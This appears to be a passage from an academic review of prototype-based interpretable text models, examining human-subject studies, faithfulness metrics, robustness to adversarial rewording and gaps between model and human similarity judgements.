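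When the model was wrong on half of the sentences, people who saw its explanations did better than those who saw random examples but worse than those who had no help. Das and colleagues then selected subsets of the responses to simulate models of different accuracy. When the simulated model was always right, people who saw both its prediction and the explanation reached 84%. When it was always wrong, they fell to 26%, and even those who saw only the explanation fell to 38%.

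When the model's simulated accuracy was 75%, people who saw its prediction and explanation scored 67%. That is better than 59%, but they would have scored higher by copying the model's predictions. This condition is the most realistic of those tested, because ProtoTEx's published scores on the full test set imply an accuracy of about 79%.

The study had no group that saw the prediction without the explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanation contributed to the 84% or the 67%. If the 59% figure covers all 20 sentences, some of the gain over it may come from the model being right about sentences that people also find easy.

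In the proto-lm study, showing workers the model's answer along with the prototypes slightly lowered their accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the workers copied the model's mistakes. The evidence for this is weak, because models this accurate would usually make only two or three mistakes in 50 examples. It is consistent with the ProtoTEx result, where prototype explanations did not keep people from being misled when the model was wrong.

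### Removing prototypes or removing text

Tests with altered inputs do not depend on what readers already know. Xie and colleagues adapt two measures from erasure tests, but remove prototypes instead of words. If $z$ is the logit of the predicted class, $z_{-k}$ is the logit without the most similar $k$ per cent of prototypes, and $z_k$ is the logit with only those prototypes, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{z - z_{-k}}{z}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{z - z_k}{z}$$

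A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In tests with $k$ from 1 to 50, averaged over four datasets, comprehensiveness generally rose as more of the top prototypes were removed, and sufficiency generally fell as more were kept. Removing the least similar prototypes had little effect.

These results largely follow from the model's formula. In the restaurant example, the complaint prototype supplied the whole unfavourable logit of 2.46, so removing it must reduce that logit to zero, whatever the prototype represents. The test confirms that proto-lm relies on a modest number of large terms, which is useful to know if an explanation shows only five of them. It does not check whether the displayed passages describe those terms correctly, or whether the highlighted words in the input produced the similarities.

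To test whether particular words affect a text's similarity to a prototype, researchers have to change the text and run the encoder again. Wei and colleagues did this with ProtoSurE by deleting whole sentences, but ProtoSurE explains a separate language model, so their results do not carry over to proto-lm. Researchers could test proto-lm directly by deleting "slow service" from the input and checking whether the input's similarity to the complaint prototype falls more than it does when they delete two other words.

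### Prototype classifiers under hostile rewording

Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested whether prototypes make classifiers harder to fool. An attacker changes a text slightly, trying to keep its meaning while making the classifier give the wrong label. The changes include replacing words with synonyms ("breeze" becomes "wind") and disguising spellings ("fo 0 lish"). Sourati and colleagues used five automatic attacks on film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. They compared prototype classifiers with ordinary classifiers built on the same encoders, freezing all but the last layer of the encoder in both.

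In the targeted tests, the attacks searched for changes that made the classifier under test mislabel a text. In the static tests, the researchers first ran the attacks on three ordinary models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and kept the examples on which the attacks succeeded against all three. They then measured how many of these altered texts the other classifiers labelled correctly.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that prototypes improved robustness in both the targeted and static tests. The targeted results are fairer evidence because the static examples were chosen to fool ordinary models, including BERT, and an ordinary BERT classifier was one of the baselines. Training an ordinary classifier on altered texts improved robustness more than adding prototypes did, but it needs extra data.

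Tighter clustering and a low number of prototypes both made the prototype classifiers less robust. Both can also make explanations easier to read, as pruning does in ProtoryNet and clustering does in PRISM. If the finding applies to those models, using a short list of well-grounded prototypes may make them less robust in ways that accuracy on clean text does not measure.

The attack metrics cover the label but not the explanation. A classifier could keep the right label after a synonym replacement yet match the text to quite different prototypes. A user who relied on the explanation would then see two different ones for essentially the same review.

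### ProtoT's stability under small changes

Yordanov and colleagues ran a related test on language models. They built 3,500 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, 500 for each of seven kinds of change, and measured how far each change moved the model's next-token probabilities. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the original probabilities $p$, the new ones $q$ and their average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

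$$JS(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Lower values mean that the change had less effect:

| Change | ProtoT | LLaMA-style | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.013 | 0.636 |
| Typos | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.076 | 0.626 |
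| Spelling variants | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.355 |
| Word endings | 0.050 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.667 |
| Contractions | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.831 |
| Punctuation | 0.398 | 0.174 | 0.443 | 0.580 |
| Abbreviations | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.144 | 1.066 |

One of DeltaNet's values is above 1, which is impossible on the standard measure, so the published numbers must use some other scale. They are still useful for ranking the models if the scale is the same for all of them.

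ProtoT is more stable than the LLaMA-style model for four kinds of change and less stable for three. Its simple average is slightly worse, at 0.185 compared with 0.173. Mamba, which has no prototypes, is the most stable for every kind of change except punctuation. The table therefore provides little evidence that prototypes make a model more stable. Changing punctuation, which readers might barely notice, affects ProtoT more than three times as strongly as replacing words with synonyms.

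Stability is only desirable when the meaning stays the same, since a model that ignored its input would be perfectly stable. Yordanov and colleagues therefore also changed the gender, negation or number in sentences. ProtoT reacted more strongly than the LLaMA-style model and Mamba to all three. Its divergence for negation was 0.081, compared with 0.028 for the LLaMA-style model and 0.006 for Mamba. ProtoT's divergence for negation was also 72% of its divergence for synonyms, the highest proportion of the four models. This suggests that ProtoT separates changes that alter meaning from those that don't somewhat better than the others, although the two tests use different sentences. The advantage disappears when measured by how often negation changed the most likely next token, which was 19% of cases for ProtoT and 23% for the LLaMA-style model.

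### Whether prototypes carry the stability

Yordanov and colleagues tried to measure the prototypes' role directly with a method they call clamping. They ran ProtoT on the original sentence and recorded how strongly its tokens used each channel. Then they ran it on the altered sentence but forced it to use the recorded weights. If $JS_{\text{base}}$ is the divergence without clamping and $JS_{\text{clamped}}$ the divergence with it, the prototype-mediated robustness is

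$$\text{PMR} = \frac{JS_{\text{base}} - JS_{\text{clamped}}}{JS_{\text{base}}}$$

A typo that moves the predictions by 0.20 normally and by 0.15 with clamping has a PMR of 0.25. A negative PMR means that clamping moved the predictions further apart. The last column shows how much clamping reduced the average divergence, calculated from the published averages:

| Change | Mean PMR | Pairs with positive PMR | Fall in average divergence |
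|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.013 | 61% | 4% |
| Typos | 0.001 | 53% | 11% |
| Spelling variants | −0.033 | 61% | 4% |
| Word endings | −0.034 | 47% | −2% |
| Contractions | −0.027 | 33% | −1% |
| Punctuation | 0.000 | 55% | 19% |
| Abbreviations | −0.093 | 60% | 0% |

Yordanov and colleagues conclude that prototypes "actively mediate robustness". They base this on the proportion of cases with positive PMR, which is above half for five of the seven kinds of change, and on the lower divergence with clamping. The mean PMR does not support their conclusion, since it is zero or negative for five kinds of change and barely positive for the other two.

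The mean PMR understates the effect of clamping because it gives every pair the same weight. Suppose clamping lowers one pair's divergence from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises another's from 0.01 to 0.0125. The PMRs are 0.25 and −0.25, so their mean is zero, but the average divergence falls by 24%. Something like this probably happened with punctuation and typos. For the other five kinds of change, clamping made little difference by either calculation.

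A more basic problem is that a positive PMR is hardly evidence that the channels protect the model from noise. It means that predictions are more stable when the channel weights are held at their original values than when the weights can respond to a typo, so the channels carry part of the disturbance. This is evidence that they affect the model's reaction to noise. For contractions, clamping usually made predictions less stable, perhaps because the weights' normal response helped. Another possible explanation is that the recorded weights fitted the new sentence badly, since a contraction can change the number of tokens.

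### When model similarity differs from human similarity

The results for punctuation illustrate a wider objection that researchers first raised about images. People judge a prototype explanation by the resemblance they can see, but the model measures similarity between its own codes. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this on ProtoPNet, the bird classifier, in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*. They could make a prototype of a bird's head match the stomach instead by adding noise too faint to see. In another experiment, they trained the network on photographs after applying JPEG compression to those of some species. The compression left slight traces in the images, and the similarity scores came to depend on these traces, although nobody comparing a bird with its prototype would think of them as the reason for the match.

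*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested image explanations, including prototypes, with nearly 1,000 people. Participants' judgements of similarity often differed from the models'. The explanations also made people trust wrong predictions, and did not help them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. People similarly followed a mistaken model in the ProtoTEx study.

One of the two main replies, *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020), keeps the prototypes but adds information about what they respond to. The method changes one property of an image at a time, such as its colour or texture, and reports how much the similarity falls. The other reply, a later image classifier called PIP-Net, is trained to give two altered versions of the same patch the same prototype, to bring its judgements of similarity closer to people's. Neither reply guarantees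 that people and the model agree about properties that the researchers did not think to vary.

Text avoids part of the problem because readers can see the whole matching passage and don't need a heat map to locate the match. They can also see a disguised spelling, unlike faint image noise. In ProSeNet's test, people agreed with the model's match well above chance, but far from always. This is some direct evidence that the model's measure of similarity overlaps with people's judgments for short reviews.

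But a reader who sees both passages in full can't tell which shared property the model used, and will naturally notice the subject first. In PRISM, two passages may match mainly because both end with the same phrase, such as "a sense of" in the earlier examples.

The compression experiment and Nauta and colleagues' reply would be easy to adapt to reviews. Researchers could add a second space after every full stop in the negative training reviews, then check whether removing those spaces changes a review's similarity to its prototypes. They could also change only a review's length or only its subject, and report the effect of each change next to the match. A reader would then know whether "Slow service, won't be back" matched because of the service or because it was short.
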